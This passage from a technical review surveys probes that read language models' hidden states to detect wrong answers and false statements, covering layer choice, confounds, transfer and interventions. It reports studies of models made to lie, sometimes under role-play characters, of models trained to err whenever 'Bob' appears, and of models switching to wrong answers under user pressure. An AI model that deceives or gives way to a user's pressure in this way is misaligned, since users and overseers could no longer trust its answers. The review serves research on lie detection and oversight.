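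The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and smallest in the middle layers. The table lists it with the other results, although it isn't a probe score. Adarsh and colleagues also trained probes and report that their accuracy often peaked in the middle layers.

| Study | Model (layers) | What it concerns | Token | Measure | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B (40) | own answer | last before the answer | ECE and AUROC | 21–27 | 53–68% |
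| Xi and colleagues | Ministral 3 8B (34) | own answer | last before the answer | ECE and AUROC | 20–24 | 59–71% |
| Kale | five open models (32–64) | own answer | last of the confidence prompt | ECE | 16–24 | 50–75% in Llama-3.1-8B, 25–38% in Qwen3-32B |
| Long and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | instructed verdict on a statement | last before the reply | accuracy | 14 | 44% |
| Long and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B (42) | instructed verdict on a statement | last before the reply | accuracy | 21 | 50% |
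| Adarsh and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | statement truth | last of the prompt | smallest angle | about 15 | 47% |
| Adarsh and colleagues | Mistral Nemo 12B (40) | statement truth | last of the prompt | smallest angle | about 15 | 38% |
| Adarsh and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B (36 each) | statement truth | last of the prompt | smallest angle | 20–25 | 56–69% |

Xi and colleagues put their plateau at roughly 60–65% of the model's depth, a slightly narrower range than the layers they list. Some researchers number layers from 0 and others from 1, which shifts the relative depth by about three percentage points in a 32-layer model.

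The table only weakly supports the conclusion that probes for the truth of statements work best at earlier layers than probes for the correctness of answers, since no study in it measured both in the same model at the same token. The angle may also be misleading. The two prompts that Adarsh and colleagues subtract differ in whether they tell the model to support or refute the statement, and this difference is the same with and without the passage. A small angle may therefore partly mean that the middle layers represent the instruction in a stable way.

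### Averaging over all the layers

The strongest evidence against using only the best layer comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*. They trained one probe per layer at the last token of the prompt, then compared the probe that did best on the training data with a plain average of all the probes' scores, taken before the sigmoid. They tested six models on three sets of true and false statements, using five-fold cross-validation. The average had the higher AUROC in all 18 combinations, by 0.006 to 0.052.

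The table has seven of the 18 combinations. Its fourth column counts how many different layers the training data picked in the five rounds:

| Model (layers) | Statements | Layer picked most often | Different layers picked | AUROC, picked layer | AUROC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | HaluEval2 | 28 | 2 | 0.824 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | TrueFalse | 21 | 2 | 0.963 | 0.973 |
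| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | HELM | 13 | 1 | 0.856 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | HELM | 4 | 5 | 0.838 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64) | HaluEval2 | 45 | 2 | 0.827 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64) | TrueFalse | 60 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64) | HELM | 42 | 4 | 0.834 | 0.885 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer moved from 13 to 28 when only the statements changed. The best layer also varied between rounds in 14 of the 18 combinations. When many layers do about equally well, the best one depends partly on which examples happen to be in the training set, so its position doesn't mean much.

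Unstable picks can't be the whole explanation, since averaging also won where every round picked the same layer. The arithmetic of noise offers another. Guo and colleagues measure each probe by its signal-to-noise ratio, s, which is the distance between the average scores of true and false statements divided by the typical spread within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose m layers all have the same s, and the noise in any two of them has a correlation of r. Their average then has a ratio of

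s / √(r + (1 − r)/m)

On HELM, the layer picked for Llama-3.1-8B had a ratio of 1.515. Averaging 32 such layers with r = 0.75 would give a ratio of 1.74 and an AUROC of 0.89, close to the measured 1.753 and 0.888. So averaging could produce this gain even if the layers mostly repeat one another, as long as each adds some noise of its own.

The results for weighted averages are consistent with this account. Guo and colleagues fitted the best linear weights for the layers from the training data, but these did no better than equal weights (an average AUROC of 0.896 against 0.897). When they fitted the weights on a sixteenth of the data, the AUROC was up to 0.092 lower than with equal weights.

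These results may not generalise far, for two reasons. First, all 18 comparisons concern supplied statements. Guo and colleagues also predicted errors in the models' own answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but there they compared their method with other detectors. Second, their probes read only the best-performing attention head in each layer, as judged in training. In Llama-3.1-8B a head's output has 128 entries and the hidden state has 4,096, so each probe misses most of its layer and gains more from being combined with others than a probe on the whole hidden state would. Lee and colleagues used whole hidden states and gained almost nothing from averaging probes on different layers.

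Averaging across layers is still a useful check, because a lucky choice of layer can't inflate the result. If a probe's lead over the model's stated judgment disappears under averaging, the lead probably depended on which layer was chosen.

### Why the signal often weakens towards the output

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), is a major source of the idea that probes work best on the middle layers. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Even then, probes on the middle layers usually gave the right answer. The best probing method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between prompts where the models answered truthfully and prompts where they didn't.

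In that experiment the truth and the model's output disagree by design, so a probe near the output can easily pick up the wrong answer the model is about to give. Later work found a similar decline without planted errors. Kale's probes often became less well calibrated in the final layers, and Xi and colleagues' probes got worse there on new kinds of questions. In three of the four models that Adarsh and colleagues tested, the angle between truth vectors grew again in the later layers when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

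The likely reason is that late layers prepare the next token. Anthropic's study of its Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, has direct evidence of this. Its method, the Jacobian lens, translates a hidden state into words the model is disposed to say. The researchers measured how a small change in a token's hidden state at a given layer changes the final hidden states at that token and later ones, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts. The result is a matrix J for each layer, and the lens reads a hidden state h as

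lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here W is the model's matrix that turns the final hidden state into word scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens returned "orange" at a range of layers. In the last few layers it returned "edly", the rest of the word.

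Xi and colleagues probed the token just before the first word of the model's answer, where the late hidden states mostly have to represent that word. A probe trained there could learn that certain names are usually right on TriviaQA, which wouldn't help on other questions. Kale probed the token just before the model's confidence rating, so the late layers there probably represent the rating the model is about to give, which is usually too high.

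The best layer can still be a late one. For Qwen2.5-32B on the TrueFalse statements, selection on the training data gave layer 60 of 64 in all five rounds. These statements are simple, and unlike Mallen and colleagues' test, this one doesn't set the truth against what the model is inclined to say. Probe performance therefore often declines near the output, but not always, which is a good reason to include the last layers in a sweep.

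### Whether the signal lies where the model can report it

The Anthropic study also located the layers that hold content the model can report. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens returned mostly noise in the first third of the model. From about 38% of the depth, it returned meaningful words that persisted across neighbouring tokens, and from about 92%, mostly the next token. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so each boundary is uncertain by about four percentage points.

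They checked the lower boundary without the lens by replacing a country's name at the input with a blend of two countries and gradually changing the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed gradually too. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country as the blend changed, then switched abruptly to the other.

Nearly all the reported peaks in the table fall between 38% and 92% of the way through the model, with Mistral Nemo right at the edge. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the band covers more than half of the model and a peak placed at random would land in it more often than not. The band's boundaries also come from Claude models, while the peaks come from open models, which may have different boundaries.

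A signal in the right layer isn't necessarily reportable either. The study uses "J-space" to mean the part of a hidden state that a small number of these word directions can account for. This part never explains more than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. When the researchers split a concept's vector into parts inside and outside the J-space, the inside part carried only 6–7% of the variance. They then swapped one concept for another while the model was choosing, for example, a sport to name. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part. A correctness signal could therefore be in the middle of the band and still be mostly unavailable for the model to report.

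The evidence on correctness itself is thin. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, gives an example in which Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, and "ERROR" appeared in its J-space. This suggests that at least some judgments about errors take a reportable form. But it is one example about code Claude was given, and it can't be compared with a probe's AUROC without a count of how often "ERROR" appears for correct code.

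Another experiment suggests that whether a signal appears in the J-space may depend on what the prompt asks. Models can track how many characters are in a line of text, which they need to break lines in the right place. When Claude continued a passage with line breaks, no numbers appeared in its J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the numbers appeared, and changing them changed Claude's answer. A correctness signal might likewise become reportable only after someone asks for a rating. A researcher could test this by comparing the J-space before and after the request.

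A more direct test would split a trained correctness probe's weights into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and check how well each part separates right answers from wrong ones. The Anthropic researchers made this kind of split for probes that detect an unstated step in a chain of reasoning, such as "China" in a question that only hints at the country. Swapping the inside part changed the model's answer to match the swap in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. Anthropic has released code for the lens that works on open models, so anyone with a trained correctness probe could run this test on it.

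## Checking what the probe is reading

A probe at a well-chosen layer may beat the model's stated judgment by detecting which questions are hard, how wrong answers tend to be worded, or whether the model is following its instructions, rather than any judgment about the answer. Researchers test for each of these cues by holding it constant, or by using examples where it conflicts with the truth, and measuring how much the probe's score drops.

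### Question difficulty

Suppose a model answers ten questions ten times each. It gets the five easy questions right nine times each and the five hard ones right once each, so 50 of the 100 answers are right. Someone could score the answers without reading them by giving 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one.

The 50 right and 50 wrong answers make 2,500 pairs. In 2,025 of these (45 × 45), the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, so the right answer has the higher score. In 450 pairs the scores tie, and in 25 the wrong answer scores higher. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (2,025 + 225)/2,500 = 0.90. The ECE is zero, because 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right and 10% of those scored 0.1 are. But two answers to the same question always tie, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5. Only 90 of the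 2,500 pairs compare answers to the same question, so the pooled figure hardly depends on them.

The probes of Xi and colleagues, with within-question AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.637, do only a little better than this score. Whichever layer they probed, choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. With 32 samples per question, it was still far less accurate than a perfect chooser, which succeeds whenever at least one sample is right. Xi and colleagues cite Servedio and colleagues for a similar finding, that hidden states only weakly separate the right response from the others a model samples.

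Kirin ran the most detailed test of difficulty, on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times per token. Each question gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

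On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the baseline, which used the model's token probabilities. Kirin then wrote a second set of 1,164 harder questions and gave the baseline six facts about each one, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it needs. Most of the probe's apparent lead disappeared, with the baseline reaching 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline alone, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

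Some of the signal survived. Among 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), while the baseline did so 52% of the time. Kirin then found that the wrong answer stated its conclusion first in 78% of the 237 such pairs in the whole second set. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. It may therefore have detected early signs of the model rushing, which often goes with being wrong but isn't the same thing.

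The within-question result also hasn't held up elsewhere. It was 53% on GSM8K and 57% on a sister model, and both intervals include 50%.

In programming, pooled AUROC can hide the same weakness. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained probes on one set of programming tasks and tested them on another. Predictions of whether a program would pass its tests transferred fairly well, but largely because the probes recognised problems the model tends to fail. They had limited ability to rank several programs for the same problem. Predictions of whether the model's own yes/no verdict on a program was right did not transfer reliably.

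### Errors the model makes every time

A probe that relied on difficulty should at least catch the errors on questions the model almost never answers correctly. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found that their probe usually missed these errors.

They took wrong answers by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to hard maths problems. From several points in each chain of reasoning, they let the model continue 8 or 16 times and counted how often it reached the right answer. This gave them three kinds of failure:

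- Capability gap: the success rate never rose above 10%, even when the model started from the bare problem.
- Lost partway: the model could still succeed at first, but after some step the success rate stayed at or below 10%.
- Near miss: the model could still have succeeded from every point they tested.

The probe was a small transformer, more complex than a linear probe, that used the hidden states from all the steps so far. Its training label was whether the final answer was right, and an error counted as missed if the probe scored it at least 0.5. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 47% of the near misses and 81% of the answers lost partway. Its miss rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of 81%.

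These results fit better with a probe that responds to how settled the model is. When a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, its reasoning may look much as it does when the model is right, whereas in a near miss it may still be unsettled. The probe of Xi and colleagues missed Qwen3-14B's firm misconceptions, which also fits this explanation.

Calibration does not prevent such errors. If 100 answers look equally settled and 80 of them are right, a probe that scores them all 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but misses all 20 mistakes. The 0.5 cutoff also makes misses likely when most answers are right, as they were here.

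The hidden states may still contain what the probe missed. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on how often the continuations of wrong answers succeeded. The first probe scored an answer lost partway above a near miss 76% of the time, and the second only 40%. The probes also differed in training schedule and other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause. But the two probes got different orderings from the same hidden states, so one probe's failure to catch firm errors doesn't prove that the model has no trace of them.

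### What a reader of the text could tell

Sometimes the text a probe reads reveals the label. In an older test, Kirin's probe used everything the model wrote before its final-answer line. A later audit found that 56% of the answers to the logic questions had already stated the right conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. On GSM8K, Kirin had cut the text where the correct number first appeared, so the cutoff depended on the label the probe had to predict.

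Even without such leaks, wording alone may predict which answers are correct. The usual check is a classifier that counts words and gives rarer ones more weight. On Kirin's first set of logic questions, it had an AUROC of 0.641, well below the probe's 0.758. But DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same tokens, reached 0.770, while a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 0.552. Of the 73 within-question pairs in the second set, the probe ranked 74% correctly, DeBERTa 72% and the word-counting classifier 75%.

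Subhnil and colleagues' text baseline used eleven features, including how often the model went back over earlier steps and its sentence length. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for their probe. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance to conclude that the probe used information in the hidden states.

A text reader's success doesn't prove that the probe relies on wording, because the model has processed the same text and its hidden states may represent the error that the reader detects. But if a second model can find the error from the visible text, the probe's lead over the stated judgment isn't evidence of information available only inside the first model. With only a weak text baseline, either the word counter or the Qwen reader, Kirin would have wrongly credited the hidden states with a clear lead on the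 first set.

### Random labels

A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit any labels on 4,097 hidden states, as long as the states don't line up in some special way. A high score on the training set is therefore not good evidence of what the probe is reading. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) found that their probes' AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. After they compressed each hidden state to 512 numbers, the difference was only 0.009 to 0.013.

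Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes for grammatical properties of words, such as whether a word is a noun. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can solve that task only by memorising the words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. Linear probes were much more selective than neural networks, which could memorise the random labels well.

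For a correctness probe, the researcher can shuffle the right/wrong labels among the training questions and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If the training and test questions don't overlap, the AUROC on the real test labels should be near 0.5, and a higher value suggests a leak.

Kirin ran this kind of control on a probe that picks the best of several finished answers. Guessing would succeed 28% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, and Kirin didn't find out why. At layer 8, on the model's first pass through its layers, the real probe succeeded 40% of the time, 12 points better than guessing but only 6 points better than its control. On the fourth pass, it beat its control by 19 points.

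Shuffling can't rule out a probe that relies on difficulty or wording, though, because it breaks the labels' link to those as well. A probe that relies entirely on difficulty would pass this control, since it too fails when the labels are random.

### Directions found without labels

Burns and colleagues hoped that CCS, which looks for a direction in the hidden states without using labels, would avoid learning the labellers' mistakes. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that features other than knowledge can also satisfy CCS's training objective.

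A probe can fit the objective perfectly by detecting any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Let f be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the probe assigns probabilities p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f to the "Yes" and "No" versions of the question. The consistency loss is [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = 0, and the confidence loss is min(f, 1 − f)² = 0. In the animal example, this probe answers "Yes" to every question that mentions an animal.

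When trained on a real model, CCS can find a direction that tracks something other than truth. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words at random to each pair of texts, and CCS learned to tell the words apart. In another, the prompt mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, and the direction followed Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

A researcher can check what a CCS direction tracks only by comparing it with labelled answers. Agreement with the labels is evidence about that set of questions, but finding a consistent direction is not evidence of knowledge by itself.

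### Likelihood, role-play and instructions

A model trained to be an honest assistant usually assigns higher probability to true statements than to false ones, and it is usually following its instructions when it states something true. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements could therefore learn to detect probability or instruction-following instead of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests that separate the three.

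They first told three models to play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly in their usual assistant role, so the models had the facts. This produced 8,916 answers, half of them correct ones from the assistant and half false ones from the characters. But a probe could tell the two halves apart by detecting which character was in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt.

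Three further tests turned one competing explanation each against the truth:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a rule that rewards wrong answers, so the model finds the next wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, and has no instruction to say so.
- Compliance: the model must give the sum 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer breaks the instruction, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

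The table shows the AUROC of six linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where a value near 0 means that a probe nearly always ranks false answers above true ones:

| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as assistant replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
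| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first five rows show probes trained with methods from earlier work. All of them favoured the answer that followed the instruction, even though it was false. Most looked reliable on the original prompts, but two fell below 0.5 when the true and false answers shared a prompt.

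The last row shows the researchers' own probe, trained on questions with a system prompt that tells the model to answer wrongly, so that truth and obedience conflict. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three extra tests are unsurprising, since they designed its training data to separate the two. Its 0.976 on role-play is stronger evidence, because none of its training data contained characters. It scored at least 0.900 on the role-play answers in all three models.

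There are probably other explanations that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all three extra tests almost perfectly, but had an AUROC of 0.171 when the true and false answers were given under the same character's prompt.

Truth probes judge statements and lies, while most correctness probes learn from answers a model gives when it is trying to be right. Correctness probes are therefore less likely to be detecting whether the model followed its instructions, since both right and wrong answers do. They may still partly recover the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which is already available from the token probabilities.

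### Negated, misspelled and translated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave an early warning that wording can affect probes. The probes they tested lost roughly 20% in accuracy on negated statements, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

One likely cause is that the probe detects whether words are associated. The associated words "Paris" and "France" appear in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. A probe that relied only on association would get every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. A loss of a fifth is much smaller than such a probe would show, so the probe probably relied on association only in part. Later probes, including the statement-trained ones in the table above, are trained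 on both affirmative and negated statements.

When a probe transfers poorly to new wording, the cause could be the probe or the model. To find out which, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order to sound like Yoda, and translating them into French and Spanish. They then retrained the probe on each altered version. If a probe trained on misspelled statements can't tell true ones from false ones, the model's hidden states don't hold that information in a form the probe can use.

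They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each token. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. A higher value means the text is less predictable for the model.

On the Azaria and Mitchell statements, a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True) each had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the original text. All three did worse as perplexity rose, with fitted slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the network and −0.64 for P(True). The decline was steepest on MMLU, where it also appeared on questions the model answered correctly. Larger models were not more robust, and may have been less so.

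Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a shallow form tied to familiar wording. Their tests may overstate this, because a typo in a name can hide which person a statement is about, and automatic translation or negation can change a statement's meaning while its label stays the same. Still, the probe remained more accurate than the model's stated judgment on unusual wording. Its advantage probably grew, because the stated judgment deteriorated faster than the probe as the wording became less familiar.

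### Transfer from one kind of task to another

Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of seven question sets and tested it on the other six. They used three small open models and probed each model's own answers. Probes transferred between TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all test factual recall, but transferred poorly to and from biology questions and school maths. Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested mostly on other factual questions, so their good out-of-domain results come from the group of tasks where transfer is easiest.

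To explain the failures, Azizian and colleagues measured the cosine between the probes' weights, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which they call nearly orthogonal. That term is generous, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space of Qwen2.5-7B would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The cosines explained only about a third of the variation in how well the probes transferred.

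A better measure takes into account which directions the hidden states actually vary along. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the test hidden states. Suppose hidden states have two entries that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests opposite directions. The weighted one is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the second entry hardly varies and barely affects either score.

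This formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items. In Llama 3.3 70B it explained 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is not very surprising, because if a probe trained on the test task classifies its items almost perfectly, any probe with similar scores will do well too. The measure also needs a probe trained on the new task, so it can explain a failure but can't predict one before anyone has labels.

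Ying and colleagues found more transfer than Azizian and colleagues did. Probes trained on one of five kinds of true and false statement (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They performed near chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, a model changed its answer to match the opinion of a user who claimed expertise. Some of those changes may not be lies, since the model may treat a claim like "I have a PhD in Mathematics" as evidence. In the second, the prompt told the model to act as a dishonest person, and a true statement counted as the lie because it went against what the user expected.

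Part of the first failure seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on four kinds of statement, excluding ethics, detected the changed answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists. They also removed that direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. Each of the first five directions worked across all domains.

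A probe trained on several tasks can work on all of them by combining narrow directions, each useful for one task. Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on all seven of their tasks worked about as well as adding up the weights of seven separate probes. Leaving the target task out of training is a more demanding test. When they did this, performance dropped substantially on every task, and no weighted sum of the other six probes made up for the drop.

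An earlier study had more success by training on many more tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA. These were the accuracies for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | TruthfulQA | Average of eight other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on TruthfulQA | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Model asked directly | 63.0% | 63.3% |

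The probe was 19 points ahead on the questions it was trained for and nine points behind on the others. When Liu and colleagues trained on over 40 sets of questions, accuracy on types of task left out of training rose to about 70%. The variety of sets mattered more than the number of examples, and an average of ten examples per set was enough for good results. Their probe combined several attention heads, and many of the wrong answers came from random choices or from GPT-4, so the results may not hold for a model's own errors.

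There is therefore good evidence that the probe beats the model's stated judgment on new questions of the kind it was trained on. The evidence is mixed for new kinds of task, where a narrowly trained probe can do worse than asking the model. Some information about truth does seem to be shared across tasks, but a probe with 70% accuracy is far from a universal truth detector.

### A probe on a model that didn't write the text

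Even if all these controls succeed, it could still be unclear whose judgment the probe recovers. Rathmayr and colleagues probed an "observer" model that only read text written by other models. The observer saw a passage, a question and a response, and the probe had to detect responses containing claims the passage didn't support. They averaged the observer's hidden states over each response at one middle layer and trained the probe on 15,090 responses that people had checked.

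On 2,700 test responses written by six models, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, depending on which of four observer models supplied the hidden states. The smallest observer, with 3 billion parameters, came within 0.015 of the best. The six writers included models whose own hidden states only their developers can see. In separate tests, leaving a writer's responses out of the probe's training data lowered its AUROC by at most about 0.02.

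A probe can detect errors without access to the model that made them. If a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote an answer (the author) catches an error, it may be because the finished text looks wrong to almost any model that reads it, including the author on rereading. That wouldn't mean the author's hidden states contained information that the claim was unsupported when it wrote it. One control is to train the same kind of probe on the hidden states of a second model as it reads the same answers, then compare how well the two probes detect errors. If the author's probe does better, only the difference could come from information specific to the author.

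This task is easy for an outside observer because the passage contains the evidence. When a question depends on memory, the observer may not know the fact. This may be why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifier did worse than their probe on questions about which country a city is in.

Probes also outperformed the observers' own stated judgments. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as its stated judgment. The AUROC ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. Authorship can't explain this gap, since the observers hadn't written the responses. However, the question included no worked examples, and the 3-billion-parameter observer almost never answered "Yes". The probe was trained on thousands of labels, so some of the gap may again come from supervision.

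### An answer over the course of a conversation

If a probe tracks the truth of an answer, its score should stay about the same when the model repeats that answer. *Not One Belief* tested this by training a linear probe on the first answers in a conversation, then leaving it unchanged while the user asked again, agreed, suggested a wrong answer or gave the right one. The probe used the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

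On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one and fell when it switched from right to wrong, as expected if the probe tracks truth. But the score also rose on 79 of the 80 trivia questions where the model repeated a wrong answer when asked again, even though the answer was no more true the second time.

The paper therefore describes the probe as following the answer the model keeps. An answer repeated later in a conversation also appears in a different context from the answers the probe was trained on, which could explain part of the rise in scores. But a general shift of this kind can't explain why scores fell on answers that became wrong.

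P(True) hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed. It fell by an average of 0.85 when the user persuaded the model to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In these conversations, the model's stated judgment was a steadier guide than the probe's.

The pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions the probe had not seen in training, and results from Llama-3-8B supported it after the researcher trimmed the model's answers. It did not hold on unseen questions for the other four models. A probe trained on single questions may therefore mislead in a conversation, but how it misleads seems to depend on the model. The test is easy to repeat on a new model by asking it again, picking out the wrong answers it sticks to, and checking whether the probe's score goes up.

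## Testing whether the model uses the signal

A probe can pass all of these checks and still detect a signal that has no effect on what the model writes. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues could decode the correctness of an answer and the model's stated confidence at several tokens where changing the hidden state had no effect on the stated confidence. To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

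### Lost before the scores, or present but not chosen

The model turns its final hidden state, R, into a set of scores for the candidate answers, S, and picks the candidate with the highest score, Ẑ. Information about the right label, Z, can drop out at either step, and neither step can add any:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

H(Z | X) is the uncertainty about Z, in bits, that remains for someone who has seen X. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* applies this to its example of a model that always picks class 0, although its score for class 1 reveals the label. The table compares that model with a variant whose scores never change:

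| Score for class 0 | Score for class 1 | Uncertainty given the hidden state | Given both scores | Given the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 or −1, depending on the label | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0 | always −1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A probe outperforms both models by the same margin, but in the variant the information doesn't affect the scores, so recovering it requires access to the hidden state.

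To tell these cases apart, a researcher can train a second classifier on the candidate scores and compare it with the probe on the same items. *Decodable In-Context State* did this with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Each prompt paired six names with six tasks, added distracting text and asked which task went with one of the names. On the 193 test questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the classifier on the scores was right 18.1% of the time and the probe on the final hidden state 14.0%. The difference in their log loss was within chance variation. Each classifier had only 20 training examples per task, so a better probe might still find information that the scores lack.

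In another test, six models tracked the value of a variable through Python programs. When a model was wrong, the probe recovered the right value about six to nine times as often as guessing among the values in the prompt would. But the probe didn't beat the model's own scores for any of the six models.

These tasks test whether a model can retrieve something from the prompt, not whether it can judge truth, but the same comparison works for correctness probes.

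### Adding, swapping and removing

There are three common ways to change a hidden state. Let u be a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let μ be the average hidden state. The example column uses the two-entry hidden states from the section on training probes, with u = (0, 1), μ = (3, 3) and a hidden state h = (5, 6) from a correct answer. The hidden state from another run, h′ = (3, 2), comes from a wrong answer.

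| Intervention | New hidden state | Example | What a change in the output shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction | h + αu | (5, 8) for α = 2 | Later layers respond to movement along u |
| Swapping in a state from another run | h + ((h′ − h)·u)u | (5, 2) | The difference between two real runs is enough to change the output |
| Removing a direction | h − ((h − μ)·u)u | (5, 3) | The output normally depends on u |

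Two papers from 2023 gave the first evidence that truth directions affect what models output. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues shifted attention-head outputs along such directions while a model was writing, which made its answers more truthful. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark shifted hidden states along the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, which changed whether the model treated a statement as true.

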